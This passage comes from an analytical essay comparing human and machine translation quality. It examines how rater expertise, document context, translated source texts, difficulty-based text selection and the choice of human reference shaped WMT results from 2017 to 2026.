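| Six non-professionals, overall | 41% | 38% |
| Six professional translators, adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Six professional translators, fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Six professional translators, overall | 32% | 56% |

All of these differences are significant except the one in the non-professionals' overall scores. The machine still led on adequacy when the raters were professionals and could see the context, which is strong evidence that those two changes don't always restore the human lead. But the professionals still preferred the human translation overall, because they gave fluency more weight than the non-professionals did. A test of adequacy alone, like both of the 2018 tests, would have shown the machine ahead.

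Three professionals and three non-professionals marked errors in 405 sentences. They attributed errors to missing context in 11.7 percent of the machine's sentences and 5.2 percent of the human's, about the same two-to-one ratio as in the 150 Chinese sentences. Without the sentences that had such errors, the non-professionals rated the machine better overall, by 49 percent to 29. Some of that gain is automatic, since the exclusion removes more of the machine's bad sentences than of the human's.

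The human translation had more omissions, additions and shifts of meaning. Popel and colleagues point out that a translator may move information into the next sentence, and a rater who sees only one sentence will count it as missing. Their own raters could see the document but still scored sentence by sentence, so such moves may have lowered the human translation's score. WMT's raters had complained about the same human translation in 2018, so the result may also partly reflect its quality.

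The study also asked people to guess whether a translation came from a human or a machine. Fifteen of 16 participants could tell Google Translate's output from human work, but most people in a different group struggled to do the same with CUBBITT's. They saw only one sentence and its source at a time, so the Python festival example might have fooled them too.

### An insurance company's documents

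The human lead could also be smaller in a specialised field, where a machine can learn a company's terminology. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tested this at a multinational insurer. They trained systems partly on the company's own translations. They had these systems and the company's regular outside translators translate the same German documents, then mixed the two versions at random so that half the segments in each document were human and half were machine.

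Ten of the company's in-house translators had 90 minutes each to check 150 segments. They corrected spelling and grammar but not style, and flagged wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors. The researchers told them the whole text was machine output so that they wouldn't spend time guessing which segments came from a machine, or judge the ones they suspected more harshly.

| Share of segments (human / machine) | Into English | Into French | Into Italian |
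|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong terminology | 5.3% / 10.0% | 11.4% / 16.4% | 7.4% / 7.7% |
| Omission | 0.7% / 3.3% | 5.9% / 5.0% | 1.6% / 0.4% |
| Typographical error | 2.0% / 2.7% | 2.1% / 1.3% | 3.3% / 2.4% |
| Edited at all | 13.3% / 24.7% | 28.3% / 37.8% | 26.6% / 20.2% |

None of the differences in flagged errors was significant. In English and French, raters edited significantly more of the machine's segments than the human ones. In Italian they edited more of the human segments, but the difference was not significant.

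These are good results for the machine, but the samples were small. In English, the difference was not statistically significant even though the machine had nearly twice as many segments with wrong terms as the humans, 15 against 8. Across all three languages, by the author's calculation, the rates are 8.4 percent for the humans and 11.5 percent for the machines, a difference that just misses significance (z ≈ 1.8).

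Mixing human and machine segments also weakened the context, because raters saw a whole document that no single translator had written. In the French text, the machine had translated the German word for a sole proprietorship the same way three times before a human segment used another term, and the rater flagged the human segment as inconsistent. The company's terminology list supported the machine. Where the list has no entry, raters mark the later term as inconsistent, even if each translator was consistent. The study is therefore a fair test of errors within segments in a specialised field, but not of which translator writes the more coherent document.

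### Seeing the competing translations

The other translations on the screen are also a kind of context. WMT's organisers planned to use side-by-side evaluation in 2026, and *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on English to Japanese texts from the year before. Each document had ten translations, one of them human. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four of these at a time, marked the errors and scored each translation.

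| Translations on screen | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.5 | 80.4 | 4.9 |
| Two | 81.2 | 85.4 | 4.2 |
| Three | 81.3 | 83.2 | 1.9 |
| Four | 81.1 | 82.5 | 1.4 |

The human version ranked fifth of the ten when raters saw one translation on the screen, and third when they saw three or four. Comparing translations may help raters see which departures from the source are deliberate, but the study didn't test this, and the gain might be partly noise. Raters also worked faster and agreed more closely with each other when they saw three translations rather than one. A translation scored very slightly lower when it appeared beside a strong one.

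### Systems that read the whole document

In 2018, showing judges whole documents favoured human translators, partly because Microsoft's system and CUBBITT both translated one sentence at a time. Läubli and colleagues gave this as one reason for their result and expected that systems with access to the whole document might narrow the gap.

Early document-level translation systems showed little improvement. In *English-Czech Systems in WMT19*, Popel, Macháček and colleagues (2019) found only a few sentences in which the Charles University team's document-level systems had made word choice more consistent. They considered the evidence too weak for any conclusion.

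Language models can now translate a whole article at once. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 most teams in WMT's main task were using them. The organisers supplied entire documents, divided into paragraphs rather than sentences, and let each team decide whether to split them further. A model that has "Ullambana" in its input from the previous sentence is much less likely to write "Python" in the next.

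More context no longer necessarily helps the human side. If a model keeps its terms and pronouns consistent over a whole article and a hurried translator does not, judging whole documents could widen the machine's lead. WMT's raters now always see the document, so its results can't show how the same models would have scored on isolated sentences. The human lead on documents in 2018 and 2019 is good evidence about systems that worked sentence by sentence, but little evidence about today's systems.

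### Video, screenshots and instructions

As systems gained access to the whole text, WMT began to give raters material from outside it. In 2025 it added screenshots of social media threads, and videos of 30 to 50 seconds with automatic transcripts. Speech was the hardest material that year, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that errors in the transcripts were the cause. Human translators working from Czech watched the video and corrected the transcript before translating it. The competing systems got the video too, but a team could ignore it and translate the uncorrected transcript.

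WMT's published plan for 2026 makes the video the only source for raters who judge spoken material. If the transcript has a wrong word, a translation that follows it is wrong too. Raters of social media posts use the screenshots. Each text also comes with instructions, such as to address the reader formally, follow a glossary or keep a drawn-out "yuhuuuuuu", and ignoring them counts as an error. A rater who didn't know the instructions might mark a formal translation of a slangy post as a mistake even though the client had asked for formality.

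Raters can also hear the translation itself. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, crowd workers who listened to translations ranked the ten systems much as readers did, but they also distinguished a few systems that readers had left tied. The researchers attribute this to speech being a richer and more natural medium. But ten systems make 45 pairs, so a few extra differences could also be due to chance.

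Machines scored much lower in 2026 on material with pictures or sound than on text alone. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues entered translations that automatic metrics had picked from the output of seven models, then analysed the human scores in *In the Blind* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 out of 100 on documents with video or screenshots and 88.6 on text-only ones. Raters may have given the first set lower scores partly because the video and screenshots helped them see the machine's mistakes. But the two sets also contain different texts, and spoken dialogue and social media posts may be harder to translate than news or software menus.

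Human translators' scores help to separate these explanations, at least for speech. In the six language pairs that had them, human translations made from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Raters with the video evidently didn't mark everyone down, and speech wasn't harder for human translators. On the same segments, Kanojia and colleagues' own entry scored 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on everything else.

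The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. The entry averaged 80.1 on spoken documents when the translation selected using the metrics came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 52.5 when it came from a smaller open model. Gemini's average on spoken documents works out at about 79, so it must have done worse on the posts with screenshots. That average is still about ten points below its text-only score, while the human translators' scores barely fell, although the human figures cover fewer languages.

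The most likely explanation for speech combines the two causes. A faulty transcript causes a system to make an error that a translator with the video can avoid and a rater with the video can see. A rater with only the transcript would probably accept the translation. Measuring how much the video adds would require ratings of the same translations with and without it.

Kanojia and colleagues' data allow a rough version of that comparison, because their automatic metric, MetricX, used only the text. On its error scale from 0 to 25, the translations they submitted averaged 2.0 for speech and 8.8 for news, so speech looked far better. Human raters rated news higher, at 82.6 against 63.2 for speech. But MetricX scored speech one utterance at a time and news by the paragraph, and a short utterance has less room for errors, so not all of this reversal is due to the video.

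## What was translated: translated source texts and easy test material

The choice of source text can bias a comparison between AI and human translation. In Microsoft's 2018 test, half of the Chinese source sentences had been translated from English.

### From English to Chinese and back

WMT's organisers built the 2017 test set by commissioning English translations of 1,000 sentences from Chinese news stories and Chinese translations of 1,001 sentences from English ones. Using the combined set to test systems in both directions halved the cost. Microsoft used the Chinese side of all 2,001 pairs as its source, so for about half of the test, its system and its human translators were translating text back into English that had originally been written in English.

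Toral and colleagues had their five raters rank 299 sentences of original Chinese and 204 sentences of Chinese translated from English. The table gives the TrueSkill scores.

| Source text | Human | Microsoft | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinese | 1.939 | 1.199 | +0.740 |
| Chinese translated from English | 0.772 | 1.059 | −0.287 |
| Both together | 1.587 | 1.231 | +0.356 |

The human lead on original Chinese is significant, and the machine's lead on translated Chinese is not. The pooled lead is also significant, but it describes neither kind of text. It behaves like a weighted average. Original Chinese supplied 3,873 of the 6,675 comparisons, or 58 percent, so a simple average would be

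0.58 × 0.740 + 0.42 × (−0.287) ≈ 0.31.

The actual figure is a little higher because TrueSkill recalculates the pooled scores from all the comparisons. With equal shares of the two kinds of text, the same calculation gives 0.23. Changing the mixture can therefore make the human lead grow, shrink or disappear even if the translations stay the same.

The ratings from Microsoft's evaluation show this more plainly because they are ordinary averages. In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) split the main pooled sample by original language. They left out the quality-control items, so some totals differ slightly from Microsoft's.

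| English version | Original Chinese | Translated Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Microsoft's best variant | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Post-edited Google Translate | 64.1 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| WMT's own English text | 61.1 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Google Translate | 48.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 |

The human translation was 2.8 points ahead on text originally written in Chinese and 3.8 points behind on text that had been translated into Chinese. The two differences nearly cancel out, leaving the half-point gap that Microsoft reported as a tie.

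This sample had only 92 different sentences of original Chinese and 89 of translated Chinese, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. But Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted a statistical model to all the ratings Microsoft had released. The human translation scored about five points higher on original Chinese, with no significant difference on translated Chinese.

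All the translations scored higher when the Chinese source text was itself a translation, and the machine translations gained most. Scores rose by 2.9 points for the new human translation, 6.2 for the post-edited version, 9.5 for Microsoft's and 11.5 for Google's.

In the row for WMT's own text, the stories that began in English are the original articles rather than translations. Raters gave them 63.0, more than ten points below Microsoft's machine translation. The WMT organisers had worried about the same effect in their Czech test, because an original can look unfaithful when raters check it against its own translation.

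### Translationese

Linguists call the typical language of translated texts translationese. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) says that translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original texts, and that they keep some features of the source language. For example, a translator may use one Chinese word for several English synonyms.

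All of this could help a machine translate the text. Simpler and more explicit sentences should be easier to translate into any language. Traces of English should help mainly when the machine is translating into English, because the sentences are already partly arranged as they would be in English. Machine-translating the same Chinese text into a third language would help separate the two effects, but these experiments didn't include that test.

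Toral and colleagues checked whether the translated Chinese really was simpler, using the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words.

The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The researchers therefore cut the original Chinese to 840 sentences, which made both samples about 22,270 words long. The ratio was 0.1927 for original Chinese and 0.1710 for translated Chinese, or about 4,290 different words against 3,810.

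The check shows that the translated half had a less varied vocabulary. It can't show whether the grammar was simpler, the sentences less ambiguous or the word order closer to English. Translation also may not have caused the difference in vocabulary. Among the articles the raters saw, those from English sources averaged 25.5 sentences and those from Chinese sources 7.3. If the whole set was similar, the translated sample came from about 40 articles and the original one from about 115. Fewer articles usually means fewer topics and names, and so fewer different words.

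Zhang and Toral's figures make it unlikely that a difference in topics explains why machines did better on the translated half, where stories from English-language media might have been easier. They compared the best system's score on each half of the 2017 set with its score on the whole set, for both directions of translation.

| Articles first written in | Translating Chinese to English | Translating English to Chinese |
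|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| English | +3.9 | −4.1 |

Both columns cover the same articles. The articles from English media were the easier half when systems translated their Chinese versions, but the harder half when systems translated the English originals. If easier topics explained the difference, the same half would have been easier both times.

Zhang and Toral found this tendency in all 17 translation directions that WMT tested between 2016 and 2018, though its size varied greatly. The best English to Turkish system of 2017 scored about 25 points higher on translated text than on original text, while for Russian to English in 2018 there was almost no difference. The effect tended to be smaller where systems were better. It was still large for English to Czech in 2018, where the Charles University system had beaten the human translation. In WMT's standard evaluation, the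 best system scored 60.6 on original English and 74.4 on English translated from Czech.

### What reversed text does to rankings

Translated source text matters less if the aim is only to rank machines, since it usually raises all their scores. Graham and colleagues scored the 2017 and 2018 systems separately on original and translated source text. Human ratings were higher for translated source text in almost every case, but the order of the systems was usually very similar. The weakest agreement they highlight in human ratings was a correlation of 0.703, for the 2018 Turkish to English contest, which had only six entries.

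Rankings by BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, were much less stable. The correlation between BLEU rankings on original and reversed text fell as low as 0.106, so a developer who relied on BLEU could have chosen a different system depending on which half of the test set they used.

Some rankings by human judges also shifted. On the half of the 2018 Chinese to English test whose Chinese source text had been translated from English, one system moved from ninth place to first and another from second to tenth. Both had been in a large group of statistically tied systems, whose order can change with even small differences. Zhang and Toral found that most changes in rank in their data occurred within such groups.

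Comparing a machine with a person is different because reversed text doesn't help the two equally. Graham and colleagues therefore reran Microsoft's comparison using only text originally written in Chinese. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk scored the segments in document order, rating about 900 different segments per version. The human translation scored 80.3, significantly higher than the post-edited version (76.6) and Microsoft's system (76.5).

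This result also helps separate the causes of the 2018 tie. The judges were crowd workers again, so the human lead doesn't depend on professional raters. But the workers now read sentences in context, so we can't attribute the whole lead to the change of source text. When the same workers scored whole documents, the human translation was again ahead, but the differences weren't significant, which Graham and colleagues attribute to having too few documents.

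WMT stopped using reversed text in 2019, partly because of an earlier version of Graham and colleagues' analysis. Their practical argument is that people seldom ask a machine to translate text that someone has translated from the target language, so a test meant for ordinary users should contain little of it.

### Why easy texts hide differences

Original text can also be too easy. If a passage contains nothing that a competent translator or a good machine would get wrong, both translations get nearly full marks. Suppose two translators are equally good on 80 percent of a test and differ by 10 points on the rest. Their average scores differ by only 2 points, which a small study could easily miss.

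Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, found that WMT's 2024 test was too easy. The best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100, and the top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

To find harder texts, they defined difficulty as the score that raters give a particular translator's version of a text in a particular language. If a system scores 60 on one text and 90 on another, the first is harder for that system. The task is then to predict these scores from the source text alone.

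The most successful predictor of difficulty was Sentinel-src, a language model trained on ratings from past WMT contests. The researchers tested it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Its best tested version reached 0.182 on the 2024 texts, compared with 0.121 for counting words. GPT-4o's ratings of how hard each text was did worse than word counts.

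A tau of 0.182 is low, but even a perfect predictor of a text's average difficulty would have reached only 0.224, because much of what makes a text hard depends on who is translating it and into which language. Sentinel-src's choices of the hardest and easiest texts seem partly sensible. It rated the single word "Washington" among the easiest English texts. Its hardest included "City get a nice easy draw at home", where a translator has to know that "City" is a football club and a "draw" may be a choice of opponent.

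### How WMT chose harder texts in 2025

WMT used a newer version of this predictor for its 2025 test, as Kocmi and colleagues describe. The organisers collected more recent texts than they needed, all written in the source language. They scored each paragraph with the predictor and averaged the scores for each document. They kept the documents predicted to be hardest, then read them and removed any that were garbled or badly formed.

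For speech, the organisers started with about 2,700 videos per language, cut a short clip from each and discarded 90 percent of the clips after the difficulty step. People then kept about a third of the remaining clips. For English news, the organisers also limited their search to opinion pieces, because these tend to have a more complex style than plain reports.

They applied the method only to news, speech and social media, because they didn't have enough material of other kinds. The English literary section, for example, was two chapters of one amateur story.

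Proietti and colleagues found that the predictor is biased towards longer texts, although it doesn't seem to favour texts full of errors. Its difficulty estimates also matched some systems' results better than others', so a test chosen this way might be slightly easier for Gemini 1.5 Pro than for its rivals. They caution that this could be chance.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

A more aggressive approach is to collect texts on which current systems have already failed. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) did this for the Last Translation Benchmark. Its first version contains 3,456 items in 109 languages, submitted by contributors up to September 2026. Most are texts of about 20 words, and some include images, sound or video.

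A contributor writes a difficult text and a correct translation of it. An online platform then has up to ten systems translate the text. The contributor looks at the systems' mistakes and writes one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy. A language model checks every version against the rules. The contributor can submit the item only if all but two of the ten machine translations fail and the human translation passes. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the errors are serious and that an expert translator could be expected to avoid them. Contributors needed ten attempts on average to produce a valid item.

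One item asks for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. The human translator chose a masculine word for health workers, which is what the rule checks for.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 of the text-only items, chosen partly for being the hardest. They also had 22 people who knew the languages score a sample of 317 items on a scale of 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them. The table shows some of the results from using Google's open model Gemma 4 to check the rules.

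| Version | Passed every rule | Score without rules | Score with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate of any system, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 34.5 percent. The human translations led Gemini's by 55 percentage points when scored by the rules, but by only 4.4 points when people scored them without seeing the rules. The lead grew to 22.7 points once those people saw the rules. Readers may have overlooked faults such as a nurse translated as feminine until they read the rules, or noticed them but thought them minor. Whoever wrote the rules had also written the human translation, so the rules drew attention to what that translation got right.

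The language models could usually avoid the mistakes when warned about them, but mostly failed to identify the problems on their own. Showing them the rules before translation raised the average pass rate from 7.3 to 89.8 percent. Having them write their own rules first raised it to only 13 percent.

### Does hard material favour humans?

Choosing texts because machines fail on them can make human translators look better than machines that are equally accurate. Suppose a translator and a machine each get 10 percent of sentences wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the sentences that the machine got wrong, the machine scores 0 percent and the translator 90 percent. If the tester also removes the sentences that the translator got wrong, the translator scores 100 percent. Selecting the translator's mistakes instead could make the machine look just as superior.

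The Last Translation Benchmark selects items that humans pass and most machines fail. Its human pass rate is near 100 percent because items had to meet the first condition to be included. The low machine scores also result partly from selection. The benchmark accepts an item only if at most two of ten systems pass it, so those ten systems can't average more than 20 percent at the time of acceptance. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality.

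The results for the 19 of 29 systems that contributors never saw are more informative. These systems also did badly, with GPT-5.6 Luna passing 21 percent of the items and Kimi K3 passing 18 percent. Contributors had evidently found weaknesses that many systems share. Developers can use this finding, but users can't learn from it how often such weaknesses matter in ordinary text.

WMT's method is less open to the objection because it predicts difficulty from the source text, without looking at the competitors' mistakes. It is still likely to be somewhat biased against machines. Proietti and colleagues compared which texts in the 2024 data were hard for a human translator and for four machine systems. The correlations between the human and the machines ranged from 0.109 to 0.137, and those between machines from 0.151 to 0.221. Since the texts that are hard for one machine overlap more with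 those that are hard for other machines than with those that are hard for people, a predictor that learns mainly from machine translations will probably choose texts that are harder for machines.

Any such tilt toward humans was not enough to guarantee them a win in 2025, when human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that people judged. Kocmi and colleagues note that the difficulty of the texts also made good human translations harder to obtain. To test the tilt directly, researchers would need to compare the human lead on hard texts with the lead on a random sample from the same collection.

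To make a claim about typical quality, a tester must first decide whose texts the sample should represent, because a hospital, a software company and a tourist have different needs. The tester would then draw whole documents at random from everything that user translates, keeping each kind of text in its natural proportion. WMT instead uses recent texts with open licences, picks subjects that annotators can judge without specialist knowledge and gives each kind of text roughly the same number of words.

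Hard texts can still be part of a representative test if the tester knows how common they are. Suppose 10 percent of a company's documents are hard, and human translators lead by 15 points on those and by 1 point on the rest. The lead for the company is

0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4 points.

The result would be 8 points on a test with equal numbers of hard and easy documents, and 1 point on a test with only easy ones. The company may still care most about the hard documents if a mistake in one, such as a contract, would cost far more than an awkward sentence elsewhere.

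## Which human the machine is compared with

The result also depends on which human translation the machine translation is compared with. Läubli and colleagues showed this by ordering a second professional translation of the Chinese news articles in Microsoft's test and comparing it with the first.

### Two professional translations of the same articles

The second translation came from a different agency, and its English was heavily edited for fluency, including a final check by a native speaker. Professional translators then compared this translation with the output of Microsoft's system and with the human translation Microsoft had ordered. The table shows which version they preferred when they read whole articles, excluding ties.

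| Versions compared | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation / machine | 52.0% / 37.0% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| Edited human translation / machine | 50.0% / 41.0% | 61.0% / 18.0% |
| Microsoft's human translation / edited human translation | 64.0% / 27.0% | 34.0% / 44.0% |

Microsoft's human translation led the edited version by 37 points in the raters' adequacy judgments, more than twice its 15-point lead over the machine. The choice between two professional agencies therefore made more difference to adequacy than the choice between one of them and the machine.

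The editing brought little benefit. The edited version beat the machine on fluency by a wider margin than Microsoft's human translation did, but its lead over that translation was not significant when the two were compared directly.

On adequacy, the edited version still beat the machine by 100 judgments to 82, but this lead was no longer significant. Microsoft's human translation had won by 104 to 74, which isn't very different, so the loss of significance alone is weak evidence that the edited version was worse.

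The results for single sentences are harder to interpret. Läubli and colleagues report no significant preference on adequacy there either, but their percentages correspond to 194 judgments for the edited version and 144 for the machine. By the author's calculation, the sign test they used gives a less than 1 percent probability of a split that uneven occurring by chance. Raters therefore favored the edited version over the machine translation. Raters had also favored the machine translation over Microsoft's human translation, by 49.5 to 41.4 percent, yet they favored Microsoft's human translation over the edited version by 56.7 to 32.7 percent.

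In these three results, each version beat one of the others and lost to the other, probably because each comparison had only a few raters, and one had only two. The direct comparison of the two human versions is the most convincing result, because the preference was large for both sentences and articles.

### What the edited version left out

The check of 150 sentences that found the machine's context errors also covered both human translations. One of the researchers, who is bilingual, marked the errors without knowing which translation was which.

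| Sentences with this error, out of 150 | Microsoft's human translation | Edited human translation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Missing grammatical word | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Total, counting each main type once per sentence | 129 | 177 | 237 |

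One article reported that executives of the Chinese retailer Suning had recently been meeting often with Apple to secure enough stock. The edited translation reads smoothly but omits "recently". Microsoft's human translator kept the word, in a much stiffer sentence that ends "for the purpose of preparing enough resources", and the machine translation kept it too.

Omissions account for most of the difference between the two human versions. Excluding missing words of either kind, the totals fall to 92 for Microsoft's human translation, 108 for the edited version and 181 for the machine. The edited version also had errors in people's names in ten sentences, as many as the machine, while Microsoft's human translation had them in only one.

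Läubli and colleagues blame the proofreading for the omissions and recommend against editing human references heavily for fluency. They had no unedited draft to compare, so they couldn't rule out that the translator had left out some of the missing content. But the edited version had the fewest missing grammatical words and the most missing meaning, as one would expect if the editor polished the English without checking it against the Chinese. Their warning probably applies to that kind of editing, and a reviser who reads both languages might well have restored what was missing.

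### Why professional translations vary

Translators can misread a source that isn't in their native language, especially on an unfamiliar subject. Läubli and colleagues give the example of someone who normally translates electronics manuals and is given a news story. Translators who aren't native speakers of the target language may write awkwardly. Any translator may be short of time, or less motivated when their reputation doesn't depend on the job. Pay isn't on the list, but a low rate presumably leaves less time for each sentence, because a translator paid by the word earns more by working faster.

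Many translation jobs are now post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output, and traces of the machine's wording can remain in the final text. When such a translation serves as the human benchmark, the machine being tested is partly being compared with another machine.

The quality of the human translations at WMT can also vary by language. Kocmi and colleagues explain that a different partner sponsors each language pair, so several agencies do the work. In 2024 the organisers checked the human translations with an automatic judge, and Russian and Hindi scored lowest. The Russian agency improved its translations after seeing the scores, and raters later placed them in the winning cluster, the top group of versions that a statistical test can't separate. The Hindi agency insisted that its translations were flawless, and they ended up in the third cluster.

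### Human translations in the rankings of 2022 to 2024

WMT has often had raters judge the human translation as if it were another system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the human translation's rank in the contests that used MQM.

| Year | Languages | Rank of human translation | Segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
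| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

A human translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Only English to German appears in all three years, so it gives the best evidence of a decline. The Japanese to Chinese and the Spanish translations have no earlier results, and the Chinese to English human translation had already come 12th in 2023.

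The share of segments with errors doesn't explain how the human translations ranked. Raters marked errors in 86 percent of the segments in the 2022 Chinese translation, which came first, and in 19 percent of those in the 2024 Spanish translation, which came eighth. Raters and guidelines changed from year to year, and the 2022 Chinese texts went through three rounds of annotation, which gave each segment more chances to be marked. A human translation with few errors can also rank low if its competitors have even fewer, and the best English to Spanish systems of 2024 made hardly any.

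Many of the marked errors concerned style or fluency, which annotators almost never treated as major. Others were plain mistakes. Wrong names made up 2.6 to 14.7 percent of the errors in the three data sets that counted them separately, and Kim and colleagues found added content in every set of human translations.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In WMT's official 2024 results, human translations were in the winning cluster for six of the nine languages that English was translated into, all but Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. Both German human translations and the Spanish one were in that cluster. It is therefore more accurate to say that the best machines matched WMT's translators in many languages that year than to say they beat them.

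### Six wins out of 15 in 2025

The table shows the 15 language pairs that had a human translation in 2025. The human translation reached the winning cluster in the first six pairs. Scores are out of 100, except in the two MQM rows, where they are penalties and closer to zero is better.

| Languages | Human | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
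| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Paid crowd |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Paid crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Paid crowd |
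| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University annotators |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Paid crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University annotators |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Paid crowd |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University annotators |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Paid crowd |

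The human translation had its largest lead for Icelandic. Kocmi and colleagues put that lead at 20 points in their discussion, but the scores in their results show about 10. For Korean, the human translation was statistically tied with two systems.

The results correlated closely with who did the rating. Human translations reached the winning cluster in five of the six pairs that professional translators or linguists judged, but in only one of the nine that a paid crowd or university annotators judged. By the author's calculation, if the raters' background made no difference, a split at least this favourable to human translations among professionals would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

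This fits the experiments in which professionals preferred human translations more strongly than other raters did. But nobody assigned raters to languages at random. A sponsor that hired professional raters may also have chosen a better translation agency, and machines may be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian or German.

With crowd raters, the human translator won only for Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had used the wrong variety of Arabic. GPT-4.1 finished just 1.5 points behind.

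The Maasai scores are too low to support any claim of parity. A human translation and Gemini 2.5 Pro's output both averaged below 10 out of 100, and the correlation between raters was only 0.17. Either the human translation was very bad or the raters had a different idea of what good Maasai looks like.

A researcher with experience as a translator rechecked the Serbian results after finding that the official raters had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong. They annotated nine versions of 40 documents and also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the English but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translation, compared with about 3.5 percent for Gemini and 1 percent or less for most of the other systems. The official scores may have underrated the human translator, who came out level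 with GPT-4.1 and the specialised system Shy-hunyuan-MT in the new check, though still clearly behind Gemini.

Professional raters don't always agree on how good the human translation is either. The human Japanese translation won outright in the official evaluation. But in the side-by-side experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, which used texts from the same contest, professional translators scored Gemini 2.5 Pro above the human version, presumably the same one. A place in a single WMT ranking is therefore weak evidence that machines have or haven't overtaken translators in a language.

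### A human translation leads in 2026

For 2026, WMT rewrote its instructions to translators, encouraged them to post-edit machine output, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. WMT wrote in its description of a related contest for automatic metrics that it expected any references to be post-edited or automatically selected machine output. In the end, raters also judged some translations that people had made from scratch.

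Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results for 16 language pairs using ratings the organisers had released by 2 September 2026. Human translation from scratch had the highest average of the 44 entries. Post-edited translation came eighth or second, depending on the averaging method.

The 2025 and 2026 averages cover different texts, so this apparent gain for human translators may not be real. In 2026, human versions exist for only six of the 16 language pairs: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, Czech into German, and Chinese into Japanese. Human translators had already won in English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese in 2025. English into Russian, where the human translator did worst in 2025, had no human version in 2026.

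A fairer comparison uses an opponent that all of them faced. The machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues entered in the contest can serve as that opponent, because they report by how much other entries beat these translations on the same texts. The last row of the table, which the author calculated from their results for the six language pairs, averages six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

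| Version | Lead over the common opponent, averaged by segment | Lead averaged by document |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Human, post-edited | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Six strong machine systems | 5.3 | 8.8 |

Both kinds of human translation beat their common opponent by about the same margin. The opponent's segment score was also lower in the comparison with post-editing (74.7 against 78.0), so post-editing probably ranked lower mainly because its texts were harder or its raters stricter.

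Human translators lead the strong machines by about half a point when scores are averaged by segment, which is well within the margin of error, and by roughly three points when they are averaged by document. Averaging by document gives more weight to speech, where translators did especially well. The human and machine rows also don't cover exactly the same texts, so small differences in the table mean little.

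Without speech, the human lead over the machine system both groups were compared with shrank to 3.6 points for translation from scratch and 2.2 for post-editing. That system was indistinguishable from the translators who worked from scratch on software text, and from the post-editors on news. The 2026 ratings therefore support the modest claim that, in these six language pairs, human translations were on average at least level with strong machine systems, mostly because of their lead on speech.

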